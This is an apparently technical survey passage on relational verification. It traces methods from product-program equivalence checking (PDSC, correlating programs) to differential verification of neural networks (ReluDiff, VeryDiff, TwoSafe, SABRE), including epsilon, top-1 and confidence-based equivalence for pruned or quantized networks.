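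Sometimes no alignment chosen in advance is good enough, because the best one depends on the variables' values. Shemer, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2019), in *Property Directed Self Composition*, show this with a function that inserts a secret number into an array and returns a counter. Nobody should be able to infer the secret from the counter, so any two runs on the same array must return the same count. In each run, one loop counts up to the place where the secret belongs, and a second loop continues the count to the end of the array.

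In lockstep, the first run to find the place for its number stops counting while it inserts the number, so the two counters become unequal. A better schedule makes the other run wait until the insertion is finished. The runs then count together, even though they are in different loops, so their counters stay equal throughout.

Shemer and colleagues' tool, PDSC, finds such schedules automatically. It receives a list of facts that the invariant may use, such as "the two counters are equal", and starts with the runs in lockstep. When no invariant built from those facts works, it changes which run moves next in one of the states that led to the failure, then tries again. The array example took 102 attempts and 19.5 seconds. PDSC solved all five examples that the researchers chose because lockstep fails on them, while SYNONYM, a leading tool for such problems, solved none. On a set of programs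 from earlier studies, lockstep was enough for every program that PDSC could verify, so these harder alignments may not be needed often.

### Combined programs that lose part of a run

A poor alignment makes a proof harder to find. A mistake in building the product program is worse, because the verifier may then prove something false about the two versions. Girka, Mentré and Régis-Gianas (2015), in *A Mechanically Checked Generation of Correlating Programs Directed by Structured Syntactic Differences*, found such a mistake in a method by Nimrod Partush and Eran Yahav. That method automatically builds a "correlating program", a product program that interleaves two versions according to the differences in their text. The counterexample is a loop to which a programmer adds an early exit:

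```
old(x):  i := 0
         while i <= 1:  i := i + 1,  x := x + 1

new(x):  i := 0
         while i <= 1:  i := i + 1,  x := x + 1,  break
```

The old version adds 2 to x, and the new one adds 1. In the correlating program, both versions share a loop, and the new version's "break" becomes a jump out of it. The jump also stops the old version after one round, when each version has added 1 to its own x. The method is therefore unsound, because a verifier could correctly prove that the two final values in the correlating program are equal, although the real versions give different results on every input.

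Girka and colleagues corrected the construction by giving each version guards, which are switches that control whether its statements run. A "break" in the new version turns off that version's guard for the loop, but the shared loop continues while either version's guard is on, so the old version completes its second round. The new construction also works from the syntax trees of the two programs, because the researchers believe a text comparison contains too little structure to interleave loops correctly.

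They proved in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that whenever both versions terminate, the combined program terminates with the same final values. The proof doesn't cover runs that go on forever, and it treats integers as unbounded. To see whether the correction made the results less precise, they ran Partush and Yahav's analyser on the original and corrected combined programs for 23 examples, most of them 10 to 20 lines long. The results for the corrected programs were more precise in three cases and never less precise.

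If a schedule only ever moves the first run, the combined program never reaches a state in which both runs have finished. Any claim about their final values is then vacuously true, because there is no such state to check. To prevent this, PDSC, by Shemer and colleagues, accepts a schedule only if it lets every run that would terminate reach its end.

Crashes cause problems even when the product program is constructed correctly. Suppose an earlier version of the divisor program also tried 0 and crashed because it divided by zero. A product of this version and its repair crashes too, so a verifier can't use it to prove anything about what the repaired version does after that point. Girka and colleagues (2017) replace the product program with a "correlating oracle", which runs an interpreter for each version. If one version crashes, the oracle can continue running the other. SymDiff handles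 failed assertions more simply, by recording them without stopping the run.

### How alignment determines the invariant

The choice of alignment matters when a tool can only use invariants of a certain kind. Shemer and colleagues describe a case in which an alignment based on the control structure requires an invariant with multiplication, while another alignment of the same runs requires only a linear one, which automatic solvers are much better at finding. In theory, any product program that carries out both runs faithfully reduces a question about two programs to a question about one. Naumann notes that the usual test of a proof system, whether it can prove every true statement, therefore can't separate good alignments from bad ones. Francez asked in 1983 for a formal account of when reasoning about two runs together makes a proof simpler, and Naumann still listed the question as open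 in 2020.

The same issue arises with neural networks as with programs. A network and its rounded copy have the same layers in the same order, and every input passes through each layer once, so a tool can match the layers without searching for an alignment. But rounding changes the weights, so equality between matched neurons usually fails after the first layer, and a proof needs a weaker invariant, such as a limit on how far apart their values can be.

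## Bounding the difference between two networks layer by layer

A network and an exact copy of it give the same output on every input, so a tool for comparing networks should be able to prove them equal. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, tried this test on two leading neural network verifiers of the time, ReluVal and DeepPoly. Both tools check a single network, so the researchers joined the network and its copy into one that takes a single input and outputs the difference between their results. ReluVal timed out after several hours. DeepPoly, which can fail to prove true statements however long it runs, could not prove the copies equal. ReluDiff, the tool they designed for comparing two networks, proved them equal in less than a second.

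### What separate ranges leave out

ReluVal and DeepPoly take a region of inputs and compute an over-approximate range for each neuron, one layer at a time.

Paulsen and colleagues show the problem with two functions, f(x) = 2.1x and f′(x) = 2x, for x between −1 and 1. The first ranges from −2.1 to 2.1 and the second from −2 to 2. A tool that keeps only these ranges has to allow for any combination of the two values:

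```
[-2.1, 2.1] - [-2, 2] = [-4.1, 4.1]
```

Both functions receive the same x, so their difference is 0.1x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The computed range is 41 times as wide because it includes values such as 4.1, which would require f to receive x = 1 while f′ received x = −1.

ReluVal avoids this mistake by storing formulas instead of numbers where it can. It keeps 2.1x and 2x, and subtracts them to get 0.1x. This stops working at a ReLU neuron that is active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others, because no single linear formula describes max(0, 2.1x). ReluVal then replaces the two outputs with the ranges [0, 2.1] and [0, 2], so their difference becomes [−2, 2.1], although the true difference lies between 0 and 0.1. Later layers multiply such errors by their weights and add them together.

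A second example compares a network with two inputs and four ReLU neurons to a copy with rounded weights. Subtracting the two output ranges bounds the difference between −25.76 and 22.93. Joining the networks and keeping formulas narrows the range only slightly, to between −21.36 and 19.13. ReluDiff's first pass gives a range from −0.53 to 6.81.

### The update rule

ReluDiff computes a range for the difference between each neuron and its counterpart. Suppose a neuron outputs v in the old network and v′ in the new one. It passes this value to the next layer through a connection whose weight is w in the old network and w′ in the new one. The two contributions differ by w′v′ − wv. Subtracting and adding w′v splits this into two parts:

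```
w'v' - wv  =  (w'v' - w'v) + (w'v - wv)
           =  w'(v' - v)   + (w' - w)v
```

The first part is the difference from earlier layers multiplied by the new weight. The second is the old value multiplied by the change in the weight. The tool sums these parts over all incoming connections to get the total difference at a neuron, including the change in the neuron's constant if the networks use one.

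For the functions 2.1x and 2x, the first part is 0 because both receive the same x. The second part is (2 − 2.1)x = −0.1x, so the tool computes the exact range. For a network and its copy, both parts are 0 at every connection. A ReLU that receives equal numbers in both networks also returns equal numbers, so the difference stays 0 through to the output, and a single pass proves the copies equal.

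ReluDiff still needs the ranges of the old values. These can be wide, but the rule multiplies them by w′ − w, which is tiny after light rounding. The first part of the rule is harder to keep small in a deep network. If 100 neurons each differ by up to 0.01, and each connects to the same neuron in the next layer with weight 1 or −1, the bound on that neuron's difference is 1, even if rounding has not changed any of those weights.

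### When one neuron is active and its counterpart may not be

Over a region of inputs, a ReLU neuron may be always active, always inactive or undecided, which means active for some inputs and inactive for others. A pair of neurons therefore has nine possible combinations, which fall into four groups:

- If neither neuron is undecided, the tool needs no approximation. Two inactive neurons differ by 0, and two active ones differ by as much as their inputs did. If only one is active, the difference is that neuron's value, with a plus or minus sign.
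- If one neuron is inactive and the other is undecided, the difference lies between 0 and the largest value of the undecided neuron, again with the appropriate sign.
- If one neuron is active and the other is undecided, the tool can use the difference between their inputs to get a tighter range than it would by subtracting outputs.
- If both are undecided, the tool can use the fact that a ReLU may shrink a difference but never enlarges it or reverses its sign.

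For the third group, suppose the old neuron is active with value n, and the new one receives n + d. The outputs differ by max(0, n + d) − n, which equals the larger of d and −n. Either the new neuron is active and the difference remains d, or it is inactive and the difference is −n. If n lies between 3 and 5 and d between −4 and 1, the difference lies between −4 and 1. Subtracting the two output ranges would give the wider range of −5 to 3.

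The last group matters most for large input regions, where many neurons are undecided. In the researchers' example, one pair of neurons receives inputs that differ by 0.5 to 1.1, so the outputs differ by 0 to 1.1. When the difference may have either sign, the published algorithm uses a looser upper limit than necessary. Paulsen and colleagues explain in a footnote that they had not yet proved the tighter limit when they submitted the article, but the proof is in an appendix.

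These rules are easy to apply by hand to the small rounded network from the first section:

```
original:  max(0, 1.1a - 0.9b) + max(0, 0.2a + 0.9b)
rounded:   max(0, a - b) + max(0, b)
```

Both inputs range from 0 to 2. If we bound each network separately, the original outputs at most 4.4 and the rounded network at most 4, so their difference could lie between −4.4 and 4. Under the update rule, the inputs to the first neuron differ by −0.1a − 0.1b, which is between −0.4 and 0. The neuron is undecided in both networks, so its outputs also differ by between −0.4 and 0. The second neuron never receives a negative number, and its outputs differ by −0.2a + 0.1b, which is between −0.4 and 0.2. Adding the two ranges shows that the networks' outputs differ by between −0.8 and 0.2.

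The true range is −0.6 to 0.2. The bound is slightly too wide because the first neuron reaches −0.4 only when b is 2, and the second only when b is 0.

### Choosing where to split

When the range is too wide to prove the required bound, ReluDiff first tests some sample inputs for an actual violation. If it finds none, it divides the input region in two and analyses each part separately. Fewer neurons are undecided in a smaller region, and extreme values that can't occur together are more likely to end up in different parts.

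The choice of input to split affects the bound. In the rounded network, splitting the range of b at 1 improves the bound from −0.8 to −0.7, but splitting the range of a at 1 leaves it at −0.8.

ReluVal splits the range of the input with the most influence on the output, while ReluDiff splits the range of the input with the most influence on the difference between the two networks' outputs. To find that input, ReluDiff estimates how quickly each network's output changes with each input, subtracts the two rates, and multiplies the result by the width of the input's range. In an example from the article, ReluVal's method would split the first input because the output depends on it more strongly. ReluDiff splits the second because the two networks respond to the first almost identically.

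### ReluDiff's results in 2020

Paulsen and colleagues tested the tool on 49 networks from three collections. ACAS Xu networks advise pilots on avoiding other aircraft, MNIST networks recognize handwritten digits, and the HAR network recognizes human activities, such as walking, from a phone's motion sensors. The new version of each network stored its weights as 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Each tool had 30 minutes per problem to prove that the two versions' outputs differ by less than a given amount for every input in a region. ReluVal and DeepPoly received the joined networks.

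| Benchmark | Problems | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
| MNIST, all pixels vary slightly | 300 | 222 | 47 | 34 |
| MNIST, three pixels vary freely | 300 | 300 | 297 | 280 |
| HAR | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total proved | 842 | 745 | 413 | 322 |

When only three pixels could vary, all three tools did well, although ReluDiff was much faster on the larger networks. Its advantage was greatest on problems where every input could vary. On one group of 42 ACAS Xu problems, it finished in under 50 seconds after checking about 66,000 subregions, while ReluVal took more than six hours and checked over 66 million.

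On another group of 45 ACAS Xu problems, ReluDiff was only 1.7 times as fast as ReluVal and left 17 unsolved. When all pixels could vary, it proved only 22 of 100 problems on the largest digit network, which has 4,096 neurons. The researchers caution that splitting inputs suits control systems with few inputs and may work less well elsewhere.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since later tools do better. The tests also favoured ReluDiff in two ways. Converting the weights from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers changes them very little, and the update rule works best when changes are small. No other tool for comparing networks in this way existed yet, so both rivals were used for a task they were not designed for.

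### What came from program verification

Near the end of their article, Paulsen and colleagues note that others had already used the term "differential verification" for checking a new version of a program against a previous one that serves as an oracle, or source of correct answers. They cite *Differential Assertion Checking*, by Lahiri and colleagues. They write that the truncated network is, "in a sense", a new version and the original network is its oracle.

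The article mentions borrowing nothing else from that field. Differential assertion checking looks for inputs on which only the new version fails an assertion, whereas ReluDiff uses no assertions and bounds the difference in both directions. ReluDiff's range formulas and its method of splitting inputs build on ReluVal. None of the article's other references is about comparing two versions of a program.

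The resemblance goes further than the citation, though it is visible only in hindsight. ReluDiff pairs neurons much as RVT pairs functions, and moves through the two networks in lockstep. The range it computes for each pair is a kind of coupling invariant. Rêve has to search for such a relation because the relation must hold on every iteration of a loop. A feed-forward network has no loops, so ReluDiff can calculate each range from the ones before it.

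### Differential zonotopes

Paulsen, Wang and Wang followed ReluDiff with a second tool, NeuroDiff, later in 2020. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeryDiff, which replaced the ranges with zonotopes.

A zonotope describes each neuron's value as a fixed number plus multiples of symbols that can each take any value from −1 to 1. For example, an input between 0 and 1 becomes 0.5 + 0.5e. Neurons that depend on this input share the symbol e, so a tool can still cancel what they have in common several layers later.

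An undecided ReLU requires an approximation. If x lies between −1 and 1, then max(0, x) lies between x/2 and x/2 + 0.5. The tool can write this as x/2 + 0.25 + 0.25s, where s is a new symbol that ranges from −1 to 1 and covers the error. With ordinary zonotopes, two identical networks get separate error symbols, s in one and t in the other. Subtracting the outputs leaves 0.25s − 0.25t, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so ordinary zonotopes fail the test even though the true difference is 0. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with a looser approximation, where the difference ranges from −1 to 1.

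VeryDiff solves this by adding a third zonotope, the differential zonotope, which describes the difference between the two networks. It starts at 0 because both networks receive the same input. At each layer, VeryDiff updates it by multiplying the old difference by a weight and adding the effect of the weight change, a rule that Teuber and colleagues credit to ReluDiff. In the example with two identical networks, the differential zonotope stays at 0, which proves that the networks are equal.

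VeryDiff distinguishes the same nine combinations of ReLU phases. In six of them, it can write the new difference using existing symbols. In the other three, where one neuron is undecided and the other is undecided or active, it adds a symbol for the error. ReluDiff often uses plain numbers for undecided neurons, which loses the connection to the inputs. Paulsen and colleagues had expected more precise approximations to help, but left them for future work.

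### How much faster VeryDiff is

Two networks are epsilon-equivalent on a region of inputs if their outputs differ by less than epsilon on every input in that region. An algorithm can always decide this for ReLU networks, whereas program equivalence is undecidable. But the problem is coNP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with two earlier equivalence checkers, NNEquiv and MILPEquiv, and two general verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN. The new networks came from pruning, which removes parts of a network, and in some cases further training. The last column shows VeryDiff's median speedup over each tool on the problems that both solved.

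| Benchmark | Tool | Proved equivalent | Counterexamples | VeryDiff's median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | |
| | α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 15.4 |
| | Marabou | 110 | 109 | 141.3 |
| | NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 37.3 |
| | MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | 7,224.8 |
| MNIST | VeryDiff | 352 | 62 | |
| | α,β-CROWN | 175 | 110 | 516.9 |
| | NNEquiv | 0 | 103 | 12.6 |
| | Marabou | 10 | 24 | 183.9 |

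The 516.9 figure probably overstates the advantage, because α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time on the MNIST problems refining the bounds of individual neurons. The number of problems solved is a more reliable measure.

NeuroDiff, ReluDiff's successor, checks a slightly different property, so it needed a separate comparison. VeryDiff proved equivalence for 169 ACAS Xu problems to NeuroDiff's 121, with a median speedup of 43.1. On MNIST, it proved 457 to NeuroDiff's 410 and was 4.5 times as fast. The smaller gap on MNIST suggests that NeuroDiff was quite strong at proving equivalence there, although it found only 48 counterexamples to VeryDiff's 242.

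The most direct test of the benefit of reasoning about the difference is to run VeryDiff with and without the differential zonotope. In the main comparison, VeryDiff proved about 15 times as many MNIST problems with the differential zonotope as without it. The benefit was largest for wide input regions.

The differential zonotope does not help prove that two classifiers always choose the same class. Teuber and colleagues also warn that the speedup may shrink as the weights move further apart or as errors from undecided neurons accumulate. The update rule pairs neurons by position, so it would treat a copy of a network with its neurons reordered as a very different network. VeryDiff refines its results only by splitting inputs, so its developers do not guarantee that it will eventually prove every true equivalence.

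### Do product networks make special tools unnecessary?

Teuber and colleagues call a joined network a product network and liken it to a product program, citing Barthe and colleagues. This is a second acknowledged link to program research. Joining networks, like joining programs, is attractive because an ordinary verifier can then do the comparison.

Paulsen and colleagues had found this approach inefficient, because the verifier approximates the two halves independently and the errors add up. According to Teuber and colleagues, Habeeb and Prabhakar challenged that view in a 2024 paper on the approximate conformance of neural networks. Teuber and colleagues reply that their experiments "conclusively" show specialized tools are still better for networks with similar weights.

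Their results support this for proofs of equivalence. VeryDiff proved more problems than either general verifier on both benchmarks. But α,β-CROWN proved 121 of the ACAS Xu problems to VeryDiff's 150. A product network is therefore not as hopeless an approach as it seemed in 2020, when ReluVal could not prove a network equal to its copy. On MNIST, α,β-CROWN also found 110 counterexamples to VeryDiff's 62. Teuber and colleagues suspect that this is because α,β-CROWN includes attack methods, which search directly for harmful inputs.

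"Conclusively" is therefore too strong a word for the general case, especially since VeryDiff's developers ran the comparison themselves. VeryDiff is a good choice for an engineer who expects a lightly pruned network to pass the check, but if the engineer suspects a fault, a general verifier may find it sooner. Teuber and colleagues suggest building differential reasoning into general verifiers such as Marabou, which could combine the strengths of both.

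### One network and two nearby inputs

Researchers have since used the same approach to compare two runs of a single network. A classifier is locally robust at an input if small changes to that input never change the chosen class. Global robustness extends this to every pair of nearby inputs. No useful classifier can fully satisfy it, because inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close, so researchers usually require it only where the network is confident.

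Athavale and colleagues extended VeryDiff's method to global robustness in a tool called TwoSafe. Both runs use the same weights, so the weight-change term in the update rule disappears. But the inputs now differ, so the differential zonotope can't start at 0.

Suppose x and y both lie between 0 and 1 and differ by at most 0.1. If both use the formula 0.5 + 0.5e with the same symbol e, the tool considers only pairs in which x equals y and misses all the others. If they use separate symbols, subtracting the formulas allows a difference of up to 1. TwoSafe gives x and y one shared symbol and one symbol each of their own:

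```
x     = 0.5 + 0.45e + 0.05s
y     = 0.5 + 0.45e + 0.05t
x - y = 0.05s - 0.05t,  between -0.1 and 0.1
```

Each input can still take any value from 0 to 1. Athavale and colleagues used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that such formulas describe exactly the allowed pairs.

Splitting also needs more care than before, because cutting both input ranges at 0.5 would miss the pair 0.49 and 0.51. TwoSafe instead splits the range of a symbol. Splitting e at 0 gives one case with inputs from 0 to 0.55 and another with inputs from 0.45 to 1, and every allowed pair falls into at least one of these cases.

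The researchers also propose a weaker requirement, under which two nearby inputs must get the same class only if the network is confident about both. The earlier definition requires the same class even if the network is confident about only one. Suppose a network labels a picture "dog" with 95% confidence and a slightly altered copy "cat" with 60%. This violates the earlier definition, but the mistake may be harmless if users reject any answer below 80% confidence anyway.

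The previous tool handled networks of up to 15 ReLU neurons. TwoSafe proved the stricter requirement for a HAR network with 500 neurons and 561 inputs in about 1.4 seconds, at a confidence threshold of 60%. However, the inputs, which range from −1 to 1, could change by only 0.001, and the network's training included a technique that tends to make verification easier. With a change of 0.01, TwoSafe could prove the stricter requirement only at a threshold of 99%. An ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons took nearly two hours at a threshold of 70%.

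### Splitting on the sign of a difference

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also studies global robustness, but requires the two outputs to be close rather than to have the same class. Branch and bound is a standard way to make an approximate analysis more precise. It splits a problem into cases, tries to prove each one, and splits again any it can't prove. Verifiers for single networks often split on an undecided neuron, with one case for the inputs that make it active and another for those that make it inactive.

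SABRE, the tool by Fukuda and colleagues, divides the problem according to which of the two runs gives a neuron the larger input. Suppose a neuron's inputs in the two runs differ by d, which can range from −1 to 1. The outputs then differ by an amount between 0 and d. Plotted against d, the possible output differences form two triangles that meet at the origin. SABRE uses a linear solver, so it needs two straight lines that enclose both triangles. Its lines, taken from an earlier tool called RaVeN, allow the outputs to differ by up to 0.5 even when d is 0. If SABRE handles d ≤ 0 and d ≥ 0 separately, straight lines can enclose each triangle exactly.

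In a small example, splitting on the phase of one neuron in one run bounds the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15. Splitting on the sign of the difference at the same neuron narrows this to between −0.067 and 0.15. SABRE chooses which neuron to split next by estimating how much each neuron's approximation contributes to the final bound.

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems from ACAS Xu and from networks that recognize digits, photographs and traffic signs. They report that it solved more problems in less time than methods that split on individual neurons. It can still fail to prove a true property, because the sign of d does not determine whether the neuron is active in either run, so the output difference could be anything between 0 and d. ReLU also keeps the output difference in this range when the two runs use different networks. The same kind of split could therefore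 in principle help with epsilon-equivalence, but they developed it for two runs of one network.

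## What to prove when two networks never agree exactly

RVT and most other tools for comparing programs try to prove that two versions return exactly the same outputs. This is usually false for a network and its compressed copy. In the small rounded network from the first section, the two versions' outputs differ, if only slightly, except where b is exactly twice a, which is a single line across the square of possible inputs.

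A typical program edit changes a few lines, whereas rounding a network's weights changes almost all of them. Pruning removes neurons that usually contributed something to the output. Teuber and colleagues write that pruning networks "invariably will change their behavior". Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, note that strict equality is often too strong a requirement. A user may only care whether two classifiers choose the same class.

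### Similar scores or the same class

Two networks are epsilon-equivalent if their outputs differ by less than epsilon for every input in a given region. If the networks have several outputs, the definition must also specify how to measure the difference. Suppose that, for the same input, one classifier gives three classes the scores (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and another gives them (0.25, 0.6, 0.15). The largest single difference is 0.1, but the three differences add up to 0.2. If epsilon is 0.15, the outputs are close enough by the first measure but not by the second.

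Two classifiers are top-1 equivalent on a region if they give the highest score to the same class on every input in it. Both classifiers choose the second class on the scores above. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, consider epsilon-equivalence better for networks that estimate a quantity and top-1 equivalence better for classifiers. *CEG4N* (2022) presents a method for quantizing networks and uses top-1 equivalence to compare the quantized network with the original.

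Neither kind of equivalence implies the other. If the old network's scores are (1.00, 0.99) and the new network's are (0.99, 1.00), each score differs by only 0.01, but the predicted class changes. If the scores are instead (1, 0) and (100, 0), the predicted class stays the same, but one score differs by 99.

Similar scores guarantee the same class if the winning class has a large enough lead. Suppose no score differs by more than t between the two networks. The winning score can fall by at most t and another score can rise by at most t, so a class that leads by more than 2t still wins. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this rule to save work by verifying a small pruned network instead of the larger original. If the correct class always leads by more than 2t in the pruned network near a given input, the original must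 also be robust there.

Top-1 equivalence carries over from one release to the next. If versions 1 and 2 always choose the same class, and so do versions 2 and 3, then versions 1 and 3 do too. Epsilon-equivalence doesn't carry over this way, because small differences can add up. After ten updates that each change the output by less than 0.1, the last version may differ from the first by almost 1. A team can avoid this by comparing every release with the first version.

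Both definitions cover every input in the region. According to *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026), a method called SimCert relaxes this by giving probabilistic certificates that a pruned or quantized network behaves like the original.

### How hard the two problems are

Unlike program equivalence, both properties are decidable for ReLU networks, because an algorithm can check every combination of phases. For each combination, it can find the worst difference by solving a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum under linear constraints.

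The 2021 article proved that epsilon-equivalence is coNP-complete, and Teuber and colleagues later proved the same for top-1 equivalence. The "coNP" part means that whenever two networks are not equivalent, there is short evidence of this that a computer can check quickly. A list of phases for their neurons is enough, because a computer can quickly solve the linear program for those phases. Nobody knows of similarly short evidence that works whenever two networks are equivalent. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give fast methods for every problem in coNP, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

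Teuber and colleagues prove that top-1 equivalence is this hard by turning a question about one network into a question about two. The original question is whether any input makes a network satisfy a list of strict inequalities, which is an NP-complete problem. The researchers construct an old network that always chooses its first class. The new network subtracts the right side of each inequality from the left, takes the largest result d, and gives its two classes the scores d and −d. If an input satisfies every "less than" inequality, d is negative and the new network chooses its second class, so the two networks disagree on exactly those inputs.

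This result concerns the worst case, but the problem is also hard in practice. Eleftheriadis and colleagues write both networks and the negation of the desired equivalence as one formula, in which every ReLU becomes a choice between two cases. An SMT solver can then decide exactly whether the equivalence holds, but they report that this approach does not scale to networks of the size people normally use for handwritten digits.

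NNEquiv, the tool from the 2021 article, follows sets of inputs through one network and then the other, splitting a set wherever a neuron changes phase. It can compare networks with different structures, but its developers recommend ReluDiff for lightly rounded weights. In the small example, the first neuron becomes inactive at about b = 1.22a in the original network and at b = a in the rounded copy. NNEquiv would have to analyse the thin wedge between these lines separately. Lighter rounding makes such wedges thinner, and linear solvers can make numerical errors on very small sets.

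### Why difference bounds don't settle the class

VeryDiff's differential zonotope bounds how far apart the two networks' outputs can be, which is the distance that epsilon-equivalence limits. For top-1 equivalence, VeryDiff solves a linear program for each pair of classes. Each program constrains the old network to rank class k first and computes the largest lead that class j could have over k in the new network. If no other class can lead for any k, the two networks always choose the same class.

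Teuber and colleagues had expected the differential zonotope to help here as well, but it made the results slightly worse:

| Digit benchmark | Proved top-1 equivalent with it | Proved without it | Counterexamples with it | Counterexamples without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned networks | 885 | 895 | 53 | 74 |
| Pruned and retrained networks | 1,401 | 1,433 | 131 | 152 |

Computing the differential zonotope takes time that VeryDiff could otherwise spend splitting the input region more finely.

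Their explanation doesn't depend on zonotopes. Suppose a tool has proved that k's lead over j shrinks by at most 0.2 between the old network and the new one. Top-1 equivalence covers every input where the old lead is at least 0, and for those inputs the bound shows only that the new lead is at least −0.2, so j might win. A tighter bound of 0.01 still allows a new lead of −0.01. The bound alone would prove equivalence only if it showed that the lead never shrinks.

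The argument applies when the old network may come close to a tie. But if its top class leads by at least 3 throughout a region, and the difference bound shows that this lead can shrink by at most 0.2, the new network must choose the same class. Teuber and colleagues call the problem a fundamental limitation of differential verification, but elsewhere they say that differential reasoning "rarely helps" with top-1 equivalence, which is more cautious and fits the argument better.

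On large input regions, top-1 equivalence is usually false. For example, suppose a classifier gives two classes the scores x and 0, and a new version gives them x − 0.01 and 0. The old version changes class at x = 0 and the new one at x = 0.01, so they disagree at x = 0.005. If a class boundary inside the region moves even slightly, some inputs change class. Earlier proofs of top-1 equivalence therefore covered only small regions around chosen inputs.

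### Requiring agreement only where the old network is confident

Teuber and colleagues propose ignoring inputs on which the old network is unsure. Many classifiers convert their scores into confidences with softmax, which divides e^z for each score z by the sum of these values over all classes, so the confidences are positive and add up to 1. For the scores (1.00, 0.99), the confidence in the first class is only about 50.2%.

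The new network is delta-top-1 equivalent to the old one on a region if both choose the same class for every input in the region on which the old network's confidence is at least delta, a threshold between 0.5 and 1. The new network's confidence can be any value.

A high confidence guarantees a lead. Suppose the old network's confidence in class i is at least 0.9. Then e^(zᵢ) makes up at least nine tenths of the sum, and all the other terms together make up at most one tenth. For any other class j, this gives:

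```
e^(z_i) >= 9 * e^(z_j)
z_i - z_j >= ln 9, which is about 2.2
```

If each score changes by at most 1, the lead shrinks by at most 2. Class i therefore still leads by about 0.2, and the class can't change. For a general threshold, the lead is at least ln(delta / (1 − delta)), and each score can safely change by anything less than half of that:

| Confidence of the old network | Smallest lead | Safe change in each score |
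|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | none |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | below 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | below 2.30 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | below 3.45 |

This makes difference bounds useful again. The requirement applies only where the old network has a large lead, and the new network needs only some lead there, so a small change no longer prevents a proof. The classifier with scores x and 0 reaches a confidence of 0.9 only where x is at least 2.2 or at most −2.2, far from the inputs on which the two versions disagree.

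VeryDiff adds the minimum lead to its linear program because softmax is not linear. With more than two classes, it therefore checks more inputs than necessary. If one of five classes leads each of the others by exactly ln 9, its confidence is 9/13, or about 69%, but VeryDiff still checks the input as if the confidence were 90%. Its proofs remain valid, but some of the counterexamples it finds may have confidence below 90% and so not violate the property. Teuber and colleagues showed that the problem is at least as hard as every problem in coNP, but because of softmax they could not show that it belongs to coNP.

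### How much the confidence threshold helps

They tested the idea on networks for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where a classifier has to sort the debris of particle collisions within strict time limits. Small networks are valuable there because they run on custom hardware. The researchers trained four networks with 40 to 160 neurons, removed 10% to 50% of the neurons and briefly retrained the rest. This gave 40 pairs of networks, which they combined with various thresholds and input regions to make 1,600 problems.

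VeryDiff proved 77 of these within ten minutes each, and the general verifier α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the problems that both solved, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of 324.5. α,β-CROWN proved agreement at some threshold for only 10 of the 40 pairs. For seven of them, VeryDiff proved agreement at a lower threshold, which covers more inputs. For the other three, both tools succeeded only at a threshold of 0.9999999, which covers very few inputs.

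The 77 proofs are a small share of the 1,600 problems mainly because most of the statements were false. VeryDiff found real counterexamples to 1,427. Some pruned networks were also poor substitutes for the originals. Removing 30% of one network's neurons reduced its accuracy from 75% to about 35%, so a checker ought to reject the pruned version.

Difference bounds account for less than half of VeryDiff's lead over α,β-CROWN in solved problems. VeryDiff proved 73 problems without the differential zonotope and only four more with it. The differential zonotope did make some proofs faster, by a factor of up to 677 at a threshold of 0.99. For one lightly pruned network, VeryDiff proved agreement at a threshold of 0.9 in 300 seconds. Without the differential zonotope, it had covered only 19% of the input region when it ran out of time, despite splitting the region four times as often.

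A second benchmark used networks that classify rice as one of two varieties from seven measurements. When the researchers only pruned these networks, VeryDiff proved 236 problems with the differential zonotope and 200 without it. When they also retrained the networks, it proved 347 with the differential zonotope and 339 without it. The speedup was largest where the weights had changed least, and smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two.

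The threshold therefore can't be too low or too high. Near 0.5, the required lead almost disappears and the old problem returns. Near 1, the proof covers so few inputs that VeryDiff often doesn't need difference bounds. Teuber and colleagues suspect that the speedup peaks at some threshold between 0.5 and 0.9.

The guarantee also depends on how well the old network's confidence reflects its accuracy. If the old network's confidence never reaches 0.9 in a region, every new network passes at that threshold, even one that always chooses the same class. Teuber and colleagues accept this because the user already trusts the old network, and they point to training methods that make confidence more accurate.

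### Comparison with conditional equivalence

Delta-top-1 equivalence has the same form as conditional equivalence of programs, where the condition is that the old network's confidence is at least delta. A later reader drew this comparison, but Teuber and colleagues don't mention conditional equivalence. They credit the use of confidence to earlier work on the robustness of single networks.

The two conditions serve different purposes. A programmer who adds a flag for unsigned arithmetic wants the results to change when the flag is on, so the condition "the flag is off" excludes an intended change. Nobody wants a pruned network to change its answer on uncertain inputs, but the confidence condition excludes those changes because they are hard to avoid and probably do less harm. It also provides the lead the proof needs, whereas the flag condition only rules out the paths on which the programs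 differ.

Conditions on programs are also often easier to use after the proof. A caller can see whether the flag is off, and so whether the guarantee applies. Whether the compressed network's guarantee applies depends on the confidence of the network it replaced, so a device that runs only the compressed network can't tell from the delta-top-1 proof alone whether the guarantee covers a particular input.

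## Why networks lack the structure that program methods rely on

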